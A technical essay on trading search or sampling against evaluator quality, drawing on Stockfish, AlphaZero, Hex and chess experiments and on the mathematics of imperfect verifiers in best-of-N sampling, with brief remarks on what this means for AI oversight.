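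The best-documented change of evaluator in chess came in August 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network. Yu Nasu had introduced the design, called NNUE, for shogi (Japanese chess) two years earlier. The original Stockfish network takes the position of each piece relative to each king as input, and its first layer has about 10.5 million weights. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the program updates the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

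The network was still slower than the hand-written evaluator and roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second. But the new version was at least 80 Elo stronger in the developers' tests, according to the history in *Stockfish NNUE*. The developers soon gained another 20 Elo by using the network only when material was fairly even and the old evaluator otherwise. This fits Kaindl's argument that even a crude evaluator judges lopsided positions correctly.

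Later releases gained much more. Stockfish's developers played releases 7 to 15 against each other in very fast games that gave each player five seconds plus a twentieth of a second per move. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was 174 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11 with two sets of openings and 217 stronger with a third. Stockfish 13 was roughly 250 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, with a range of 239 to 294.

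Converting these gains into computation requires a value for doubling the thinking time. In a forum thread, *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Kai Laskos put it at about 70 Elo and predicted that it would fall to 50 by 2017. At those values, a gain of 250 Elo is worth

2^(250/70) ≈ 12 to 2^(250/50) = 32

times as much computation. Laskos was giving a rough estimate and a forecast, but Stockfish's developers have measured something similar. With eight times as long to think, an earlier version with the old evaluator gained 218 Elo in games that gave the slower side a minute, or about 73 per doubling.

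But a doubling is worth much more in very fast games, like those that produced the 250 Elo gain. In the same five-second tournament, Stockfish 11 gained a little over 40 Elo from 20% more time. That is about a quarter of a doubling, so a full doubling would be worth roughly 150 Elo. The estimate of how much search the evaluator is worth therefore depends heavily on the value used for a doubling.

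| Improvement | Gain in Elo | Factor at 150 per doubling | Factor at 70 | Factor at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network added to Stockfish | 80 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Stockfish 12 over Stockfish 11 | 174 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 11 |
| Stockfish 13 over Stockfish 11 | 250 | 3.2 | 12 | 32 |

In five-second games, then, the 250-Elo lead was worth only about three times the computation. If the lead stayed the same size in slower games, a reasonable estimate is 12 times the computation for one-minute games, and 32 times for longer games in which doubling the computation adds 50 Elo. Leads often stay about the same size when the time limit is longer. When the developers allowed six times as long, Stockfish 8's lead over Stockfish 7 went from 96 to 100 Elo, and Stockfish 10's lead over Stockfish 9 went from 71 to 66.

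The larger gains also include improvements that the developers made to the search between releases. The 80 Elo gain comes closest to isolating the network's effect, but it comes from an early version of the network. All of these factors are in terms of computing time. In terms of positions searched, they are about twice as large, because the network halved the search speed.

Even perfect knowledge can add little strength if it covers only a small part of the game. Endgame databases give the exact result of every position with up to six pieces, including the kings. Adding them made Stockfish 11 about 16 Elo stronger in ten-second games, as much as it would have gained from running about 7% faster. They added 7 Elo to Stockfish 12 and less than 3 to Stockfish 15, whose evaluation and search presumably left fewer endgame mistakes to correct.

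### Draws and self-play

Frequent draws shrink the Elo difference between two programs but don't necessarily change how much extra time the weaker one would need to catch up. Stockfish's developers therefore also measure strength by giving the older version more time until the two are level. They did this with Stockfish 14 (2021) and Stockfish 17 (2024). Some matches used ordinary openings, while others started from positions that clearly favoured one side, which reduces draws. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead in Elo.

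| Time for Stockfish 14 | 10-second games, lopsided openings | 10-second games, ordinary openings | 1-minute games, lopsided openings | 1-minute games, ordinary openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 108 | 164 | 72 |
| 4 times as much | 42 | 11 | 88 | 19 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | −5 | 63 | 12 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | −15 | 46 | 7 |

With equal time and lopsided openings, Stockfish 17's lead was practically the same in ten-second and one-minute games, at about 165 Elo. But to catch up, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 in the ten-second games and about sixteen times as much in the one-minute games. The factor of sixteen is extrapolated, since the largest handicap tested was eight, but at eight Stockfish 17 was still ahead in the one-minute games with both sets of openings. Converting the 165 Elo lead at a fixed value per doubling of time would miss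 this difference, because it gives the same factor for both time limits.

Draws had a large effect on the Elo figures. The developers play each opening twice with colours reversed. In one-minute games with equal time, 62% of these pairs ended level with ordinary openings, compared with 15% with lopsided ones, and Stockfish 17's lead was less than half as large with ordinary openings. In ten-second games, the older version needed between five and seven times as much time to match Stockfish 17 with either set of openings. This time factor is therefore less sensitive to draws than Elo is, but it reflects three years of improvements to the whole program, not just the evaluator.

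Testing versions of the same engine against each other can also inflate the Elo difference between them. In tests between Stockfish versions, Stockfish 13 was 631 Elo ahead of Stockfish 3. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) found a difference of 379 on an independent list that rates them against many engines. Reducing the 250 Elo in the same proportion leaves 150, and at 70 Elo per doubling, the factor falls from 12 to about 4.

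But self-play also inflates the value of extra search, by about two and a half times for Alsakka's network. If the 70 Elo per doubling shrank by the same proportion, the factor would rise to about 40. Correcting only one of the two figures is therefore misleading, and the size of both corrections is unknown for this change. The safest conversion uses a gain and a value per doubling measured against the same opponents at the same time limit.

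### Old engines on new computers

Giving an old engine much more computation directly tests whether more search can make up for decades of software improvements. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed such a test, comparing Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, with a recent champion version of Stockfish on both old and new hardware. For the old hardware, he suggested using whichever modern engine plays best with very little computation, because developers tune their programs to the machines of their day.

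The forum contributor hippke first compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13. Computers became about eight times faster over those years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation raised its rating by 189 Elo, half of the gap between the two versions on the independent rating list.

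The 32-fold figure also helps to check the estimates for the neural network. It covers every improvement over eight years, including the network, so the network's share in fast games must be smaller. The network accounts for 250 of the 631 Elo gained in self-play, or about 40%. A 32-fold gain is five doublings, and 40% of five doublings is two, or a factor of four. This division is rough, but the result is closer to the factor of three from the five-second games than to 12 or 32.

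hippke used Rebel 6, a mid-1990s engine, as the older opponent because Fritz from that period would not run with modern testing software. Rebel searching 16 million positions per move played as well as Stockfish 13 searching 20,000. At that level of play, the modern engine therefore needed to search only 1/800 as many positions.

Next, hippke let both engines search about 17.5 million positions per move. In 1,911 games Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 941 Elo behind Stockfish, give or take 63. Modern hardware let Rebel search nearly 200 times as many positions as it could on a 1994 computer, but by hippke's estimate this added only 274 Elo, or 36 Elo per doubling of positions searched. At this rate Rebel would need another 26 doublings, or about 70 million times as much computation, to catch Stockfish at full strength.

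Slowing Stockfish down to Rebel's level takes a factor of 800, while speeding Rebel up to Stockfish's level takes a factor of 70 million. The first is much smaller because programs that search few positions benefit greatly from every extra one, so Stockfish loses a lot of strength with each halving, whereas Rebel gains little from each doubling. Christiano noticed the same asymmetry in hippke's earlier tests with Stockfish 8. He concluded that modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, but that the old programs could not in practice be scaled up to modern strength.

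The 70 million figure is much less certain than the 800. It assumes that each doubling keeps adding the same amount of Elo, so it is too low if returns continue to fall. It also depends on the estimate of 274 Elo, which hippke obtained by comparing a 1996 rating list with a modern one that used different opponents. If Rebel had really gained 100 points more, the factor would be about 600,000.

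## What do AlphaZero scaling studies add?

AlphaZero-style programs let researchers measure how much search a given improvement in judgement can replace. Comparing Rebel with Stockfish cannot show this, because the two differ in their evaluators, their search methods and nearly everything else. In AlphaZero-style programs, the evaluator is a neural network that improves with training, and researchers can measure both training and search in arithmetic operations. By training many small networks, they can work out how much additional training makes up for a given reduction in search, and vice versa.

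### One network, two outputs

AlphaZero's network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which scores the position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The policy therefore serves as a generator of moves and the value as a verifier.

As each simulation moves down the tree, it follows the move with the highest score on

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average value of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves at that node, and c is a constant. Everything after Q is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high P and a low n.

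Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a node 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with an average value of 0.10 and a policy probability of 0.5, so that move scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or 0.16. It has tried another move only twice, with an average value of 0.05 and a policy probability of 0.05. That move scores 0.05 + 0.05 × 10/3, or 0.22, so the search tries it next. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so the value output matters more as the search continues. At the end, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

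During self-play, the policy learns to imitate the search's choices. The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so imitating it improves the policy. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this works only while the value estimates are accurate enough. The value output also has less to learn from than the policy does. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that every position supplies a policy target as soon as the search finishes, but a value target only when the game ends.

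### Hex, from random to perfect play

Jones studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games, 1,024 for each pairing.

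A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo. A player rated −500 is 500 points below perfect play, and a curve that flattens near zero does so because the players have almost no room left to improve.

All the players searched 64 nodes per move, both in training and in these games. For each board size and amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating any network reached. This rating stayed near the level of random play at first, then rose about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute until it reached perfect play. That is 150 Elo per doubling, enough to score about 70% against a network with half the training compute. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven, and the curves from small boards predicted those for larger ones well.

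Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 nodes. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about one fifteenth as much compute at test time (when it plays) to be equally strong.

### Reading an equal-strength line

Jones's chart of this trade has training compute on one axis and test-time compute on the other, both on logarithmic scales. Each line joins the cheapest combinations that reach a particular rating. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, the trade along a line is

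test-time compute × (training compute)^1.18 = constant.

Suppose a network needs a 450-node search to reach some rating. A network of the same size needs 450/15 = 30 nodes with ten times the training, and two nodes with a hundred times the training. Because no search is smaller than one node, training beyond that point makes the player stronger instead of reducing the search it needs. A network with a tenth of the original training would need 6,750 nodes, about 13 times the largest search Jones tried.

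Searching 15 times as much replaces about a tenfold increase in training. At that rate, going from 1 node to 512 replaces log 512 / log 15 = 2.3 tenfold increases, or about 200 times the training. Going from random to perfect play on the 9×9 board is a gain of about 2,000 Elo, which takes four tenfold increases. Even if the exchange rate held across the whole range, the searches Jones tested would replace only a little over half of those four increases.

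Different points on an equal-strength line can belong to different networks, whichever reach the rating with the least compute, so the line also doesn't show what happens when one network searches more. Jones found that a single snapshot of a network follows an S-shaped curve, where extra search helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. An overseer who cannot improve their judgement is like a single snapshot, so the 15-for-10 rate does not apply to them.

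The flattening at the top could mean that the evaluator is limiting the player's strength, or that the player is approaching perfect play. A 512-node search is far from exhaustive on a 9×9 board, so the player still depends on its evaluator.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to the curve of one snapshot, a network with two layers of 128 neurons. Their formula allows the slope to change at one or more breaks. With a single break it is

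y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where y is the rating and x the amount of search. The break comes at d, f sets how gradual it is, c₀ and c₁ set the slopes, b sets the scale, and a is the limit that y approaches as search increases. They fitted the formula to some of the points and found that it accurately predicted others with more search. The networks had all trained with 64-node searches, so only the search during play varied.

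This shows that the gain from extra search is predictable over the range Jones measured. It is weak evidence about larger searches, because the data end at 512 nodes and the formula includes a limit whether or not the game has one.

### A toy model with perfect judgement

Jones noticed that a player with twice the compute of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time, and he credits Paul Christiano with a toy model that gives the same figure. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other draws 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 20/30. A player with k times as many draws as its opponent wins with probability k/(k + 1).

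The toy model matches the Hex results only approximately. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) express playing strength as a power of compute and estimate the exponent in Jones's data at about 1.3, whereas the toy model implies exactly 1. A player with ten times its opponent's compute would score 91% in the toy model and about 95% with the 500 Elo advantage Jones reports.

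The toy model closely resembles best-of-N sampling, but it assumes that each player recognises its own best number. A player who draws a million numbers and plays one at random beats an opponent who plays the best of nine only one time in ten. The model therefore doesn't show that a weak overseer can keep improving just by drawing more answers.

Imperfect judgement also limits what extra draws can add. Suppose a player finds its best number 80% of the time and otherwise plays one at random. Against the best of nine, even unlimited draws give it a winning probability of only

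0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A player with perfect judgement reaches the same 82% with 41 draws. In Hex, more training improves both the moves a network proposes and its ability to judge them, so the rough agreement with the toy model doesn't show what happens when only the number of draws increases.

### Which output gets better?

Neumann and Gros trained similar players for Connect Four and Pentago, two games about making lines of pieces. In both games, strength grew with training compute to the power 0.55. That is 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, less than half of what Jones found for Hex. They could not explain the difference but suggested that the games or the network design might be responsible. Jones's exchange rate may therefore also be specific to Hex.

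Researchers also compared fully trained Connect Four networks that had the same compute for each move. Small networks need less compute per search step, so the smallest could search up to about a hundred times as many steps as the largest. Larger networks still played better up to a certain size, because their better outputs improved play more than the extra search would have. That size was generally larger when the compute budget was larger. With a fixed budget, then, neither the smallest judge with the most search nor the best judge with almost no search is reliably the right choice.

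A larger network differs in both policy and value, so this comparison doesn't isolate judgement either. Neumann and Gros checked both outputs against a perfect Connect Four solver, using positions from randomly played games. The larger networks were much stronger, but their value error was almost the same and their policy error was only modestly lower. Taken alone, this would suggest that better evaluation contributed little to the gain in strength.

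The choice of positions mattered. When Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, repeated the value test on positions from the networks' own training games, the larger networks' values were clearly closer to the solver's. Random play produces many positions that a competent player never has to judge. A test of an overseer could mislead in the same way if its answers differ from those the overseer will have to choose between.

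An evaluator can improve on most positions and still lead to worse play. In Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, strength rose with network size and then fell. Both games often finish with only a few pieces or seeds left, so the same late positions recur often in training. In Oware, the larger networks predicted these endings better and the openings worse. The largest network's average error fell during training, but its error on early positions fell and then rose. Neumann and Gros argue that this is a bad trade-off, because search can solve most endings without the network but depends on it in the openings. They are less sure of the cause, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

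They also say that random values alone would make AlphaZero play almost at random, while a policy that gave every move the same probability would only somewhat weaken it. They offer this as an explanation of how the search works, without reporting measurements. The explanation follows from the search formula, in which the policy's influence fades as visits accumulate. It cannot hold for a one-node search, where the policy alone chooses the move.

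Neither Jones nor Neumann and Gros ran a direct test, which would combine the policy of a strong snapshot with the value function of a weak one and measure how playing strength changes with search. This would resemble oversight, where a capable system proposes and a weaker one judges.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

The best-known comparison of play with and without search comes from Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports a rating of 5,185 Elo for AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it played the move to which its policy network gave the highest probability. At a difference of 2,130 points, the version without search would score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with search, so the estimated gap depends on results against programs of intermediate strength.

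A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds allows 20,000 simulations, a little over 14 doublings from a single simulation. Each doubling added about 150 Elo on average. The final network was larger and probably slower, which would make the average gain per doubling slightly higher. The average doesn't show whether the last doubling added as much as the first.

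*Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) takes this gap as a hint that better policy training cannot easily replace search. The same tournament also provides evidence for the opposite view. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 while searching with 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network came within 89 points of that rating without search. Training had replaced nearly everything that search added to the older program, but adding search to the better network still made it far stronger.

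Silver and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating the evaluator. They trained several network designs on the same games and gave each the same search time. Combining the policy and value in one network, instead of using two, slightly reduced accuracy in predicting professional players' moves, but it also reduced the error in predicting the winner and made the program about 600 Elo stronger. Better evaluation is a plausible reason, though part of the gain came from the combined network running faster. Predicting human moves is also a poor measure of a policy, since a network trained on human games predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse.

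Search can make up for faults in both the policy and the value. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports experiments in which AlphaZero played optimally with search although neither its policy nor its value was optimal. In one position, the policy chose a winning move while the value predicted a loss.

### Chess without search

Chess gives a clearer comparison because researchers have tested the policy and value outputs separately. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The policy player makes the move with the highest probability. The value player evaluates the position after every legal move and chooses the move that leads to the best-rated one, so it is doing a one-ply search of about 30 positions.

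| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela's lead | 515 | 426 | 388 |

Leela keeps three-quarters of its lead when both programs search, so the gains from better networks and more search were mostly additive. Using its value output to judge about 30 positions, Leela came within 52 Elo of AlphaZero searching with 400 simulations. AlphaZero therefore evaluated roughly 13 times as many positions, though the ratio in computing time could be quite different because the networks are not the same size.

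The value player beat the policy player by 215 Elo for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a difference of only 38 Elo for a newer network, from 2347 to 2385, though the value player used about 20 times the computation. This is likely because a well-trained policy already proposes the move that the value output would choose. If so, a judge adds little when the generator already makes mostly the same choices. In these programs the judge and generator are parts of the same network, so the results don't show what a judge much weaker than the generator would add.

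Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own networks to play without search. They used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor thread. They then trained networks to predict those evaluations. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It had a little help from Stockfish in finishing games that were already won.

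Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, or that the ratings of people and programs are not comparable. The Stockfish that supplied its training data was rated 2713 against programs, so the network had learned much, but not all, of what Stockfish found by searching. The network still relied on search indirectly, because Stockfish had done that searching before training began.

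Tests on single positions make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with 400 simulations, but was 171 Elo weaker in games. Players make dozens of moves in a game, so a small difference in accuracy per move can decide the result. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports similarly close puzzle scores after an improvement in how the network learns values.

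The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a rating list for computer programs, which uses a different scale from Lichess's.

But even an enormous search can fail to correct a mistaken evaluation. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, using one of their networks, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its advantage as equivalent to seven pawns. Its estimate stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Their largest network, with no search, put the chance of a draw at 76% and assigned 93% of its policy to the only move that held the position.

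This is one example, chosen by the network's developers, but it shows how search can fail. Looking further ahead usually leads to positions that are easier to judge. But in a fortress nothing changes, so the evaluator misjudges the positions at the end of the search in the same way as the one at the start.

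## When does an imperfect verifier cap what sampling can achieve?

Sampling more answers is like searching deeper in the fortress that Stockfish misjudged, because each new answer is no easier to judge than the last. Whether more samples help depends on the kind of errors the verifier makes. The success rate can level off, keep rising with each gain taking more samples than the last, or rise and then fall back to the rate for a single answer.

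### A verifier that accepts or rejects

Suppose a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ, its true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false acceptance rate. Each answer is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted overall with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The system draws N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

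Picking an accepted answer at random is equivalent to shuffling the answers and taking the first one the verifier accepts. That answer is correct with probability a/s. The verifier accepts at least one answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Iyengar proves:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More samples raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, which pushes the second factor towards 1. They don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct, so the success rate approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

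If p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then a = 0.18 and s = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The table compares this case with one that has a stricter verifier and one that has a better generator.

| Samples | Coverage at p = 0.2 | Success at p = 0.2, f = 0.1 | Success at p = 0.2, f = 0.02 | Success at p = 0.4, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% | 36% |
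| 5 | 67% | 54% | 61% | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 81% | 85% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 91% | 86% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 92% | 86% |

With p = 0.2 and the laxer verifier (f = 0.1), all the samples after the fifteenth add less than one percentage point in total. Matching the stricter verifier takes a few extra samples at first, then many more, until no number is enough. To reach 60% success, the laxer verifier needs seven samples and the stricter one needs five. To reach 69%, the laxer verifier needs 19 and the stricter one needs seven. The stricter verifier also reaches 70% with seven samples, but the laxer one cannot reach it with any number.

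The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted answers, the ratio of correct to wrong is

p/(1 − p) × τ/f.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applies the same relation to drug development, where each round of tests multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidate drugs by τ/f. In the example, the verifier multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 9, giving 2.25 to 1. Cutting f to 0.02 raises the multiplier to 45. Raising τ to 1 instead raises it only to 10, which lifts the ceiling from 69% to 71%.

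Difficult questions need a much better verifier. If the model is right one time in a hundred, the verifier with f = 0.1 has a ceiling of 8%, and reaching 90% would take a false acceptance rate of about one in a thousand. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof has no ceiling below 100%. This holds even if the checker rejects many correct proofs, because the system can draw more samples, as long as the checker doesn't reject every correct proof.

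A better generator also raises the ceiling if f stays the same, but f may change, because it is the share of that particular generator's wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Doubling p from 0.2 to 0.4 would leave the ceiling at 69% if f rose from 0.1 to 0.27. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the unit tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o.

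Even so, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that, on the same problems, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be correct if it comes from a stronger model. The paper's main argument follows from the ceiling. If a weak model's accepted answers are right 69% of the time, no amount of sampling will let it match a model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt.

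The formula assumes that the answers to a question are independent. Iyengar warns that it leaves out dependence such as near-duplicate answers. But repetition alone doesn't invalidate the formula if the model starts afresh each time. If one persuasive mistake makes up a third of the model's wrong answers, it adds a third to f on that question. The formula fails when later answers build on earlier ones.

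### Questions of mixed difficulty

The ceiling for a set of questions is the average of each question's ceiling, which can be far below the ceiling calculated from the average solve rate. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving each question in half the set and no chance of solving the others. Its average solve rate is still 20%, but the ceiling is half of 86%, or 43%, instead of 69%.

Hou's experiment shows that the effect can be large. The grader with 10% of its verdicts flipped had τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With that grader, if the model had solved every question at its average rate of 21%, success at 32 samples would have been 71%, but Hou measured 53%.

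Mixed difficulty also explains how extra samples can do harm when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and submitting nothing scores zero. On any one question, extra samples make an acceptance more likely without changing the odds that it is right, so drawing more either always raises the expected score or never does. In the mixed set, most of the solvable questions get an accepted answer early, while wrong answers to the impossible ones keep being accepted. The average score peaks at 0.15 points with three samples and is negative from twelve onwards. Stroebl and colleagues make this argument about programs, where an undetected bug can do more harm than a working program does good.

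### Choosing the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, and the system submits the answer with the highest score. As N grows, the submitted answer's score rises, so the verifier's accuracy on high-scoring answers matters more than its average accuracy.

Suppose two verifiers sort answers into three levels.

| Score | Correct answers, verifier A | Wrong answers, verifier A | Correct answers, verifier B | Wrong answers, verifier B |
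|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Middle | 40% | 28% | 80% | 13% |
| Low | 20% | 70% | 10% | 77% |

The verifiers are equally accurate on average. Given one correct and one wrong answer, each scores the correct one higher 80% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUROC of 0.8). With a solve rate of 20% and ties broken at random, best-of-N gives the following success rates.

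| Samples | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 47% | 38% |
| 10 | 62% | 34% |
| 100 | 83% | 20% |

At least one of 100 answers will almost certainly have a high score, so only the top row of the first table still matters. With verifier A, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of all answers are correct and score high, while 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6% are wrong and score high, so 83% of high-scoring answers are correct. Verifier B gives high scores to correct and wrong answers equally often, so picking a high-scoring answer is no better than picking any answer at random.

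Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved the general result. They use the ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold for accepting an answer falls. If k is the slope at the start of the curve, where the verifier accepts only the very highest scores, success approaches

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

This is the accept-or-reject ceiling with k in place of τ/f, where k is 20 for verifier A and 1 for verifier B. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the ceiling is 100%. The average accuracy determines only the gain from the second sample, which is p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1), or about ten points for both verifiers.

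We cannot predict the limit from early results. Dorner and colleagues proved that for any best-of-N curve that levels off below 100%, there are verifiers whose curves match it arbitrarily closely up to any chosen number of samples and then approach 0% or 100%. If a higher score always means that an answer is more likely to be correct, the curve cannot fall, but early results still cannot rule out a climb to 100%. In their tests on one grade-school mathematics question, several verifiers gave almost identical results up to three samples and then diverged.

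The choice of selection rule can matter as much as the verifier. In rejection sampling, a system keeps drawing answers until one scores above a threshold, instead of taking the best of a fixed number (best-of-N). If the system accepts only high scores from verifier A, it draws 10.4 answers on average and succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 62% for best-of-10. Best-of-10 does worse because 36% of the time none of its ten answers has a high score, so it returns a lower-scoring one. Dorner and colleagues show that when higher scores are more reliable, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, though both methods approach the same limit.

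With verifier B, accepting any answer that gets a middle or high score gives 49% success, while best-of-N never exceeds 38%. Iyengar tested whether picking the highest-scoring answer beats accepting or rejecting answers on real data, using Weaver, a score that combines several weak verifiers. On the competition problems of MATH-500, picking the highest score succeeded 86 to 93% of the time, against about 81% when AI judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking the highest score succeeded about 43% of the time, against 46 to 49% when a single judge accepted or rejected answers.

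### Scores with normally distributed errors

Answers often vary in quality rather than being just right or wrong. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed, and the verifier's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The correlation r between score and quality then describes the verifier completely.

On average, an answer whose score is u standard deviations above the mean has a quality r × u standard deviations above the mean. If m(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected quality of the selected answer is therefore

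r × m(N).

Plant and animal breeders use this formula to predict the improvement from selecting the best individuals, as *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* explains. The predicted improvement has no ceiling, because m(N) keeps growing with N, but the growth is very slow. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, m is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and only 6.45 for ten billion.

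A perfect verifier choosing the best of 10 gets an average quality of 1.54. A verifier with r = 0.5 has to reach an m of 3.08 to match it, which takes about 570 samples. Matching the perfect verifier's best of 100 means reaching 5.02, which takes about two million. These figures use a formula by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, which covers samples of up to 100 million:

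m(N) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)^4.

| Correlation with quality | Samples to match a perfect best of 10 | Samples to match a perfect best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 230 |
| 0.7 | 44 | 3,400 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 39,000 |
| 0.5 | 570 | 2 million |

For r = 0.5, the exchange rate is 57 at the lower target and about 20,000 at the higher one. Matching a perfect verifier's best of 1,000 would take more than ten billion samples. For very large N, m(N) is close to √(2 ln N), so the number of samples needed is roughly the perfect verifier's number raised to the power 1/r², which is the fourth power when r = 0.5. At these smaller sizes the rule overestimates the number of samples, giving 10,000 instead of 570 for the lower target, but it shows why no single exchange rate holds for every target.

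Small improvements in the verifier therefore greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces it by about four-fifths at the lower target and 98% at the higher one. Scannell and Bosley found the same in a similar model of drug screening, where the verifier is a laboratory test and the samples are molecules. When good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test and the clinical outcome can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of molecules screened. When the correlation is very low, screening more molecules hardly helps.

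They offer this to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, even though chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year in the 1980s and 1990s. They hypothesize that the available laboratory tests became worse at predicting what works in patients. The model shows that a modest decline would be enough, but not that it happened.

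A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for an AI verifier. *UniScale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between a verifier's scores and correctness, and an AUROC of 0.81, over 105,840 answers to 210 questions. These figures may overstate how well the verifier can choose between answers to the same question, because it could get some credit for giving higher scores to answers on easy questions. For a verifier of software repairs, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within a task.

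To compare this case with the accept-or-reject verifier, suppose the best fifth of answers count as correct. The verifier with r = 0.5 then picks a correct answer about 47% of the time from 10 samples, 78% from 570 and 97% from two million. The accept-or-reject verifier does better from 10 samples, at 66%, but never gets past 69% however many samples it checks.

The two-million figure holds only if quality and errors both follow a normal distribution out to scores five standard deviations above average. A sample of ten or even a thousand answers would include too few scores that high to check this.

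### Rare but enormous errors

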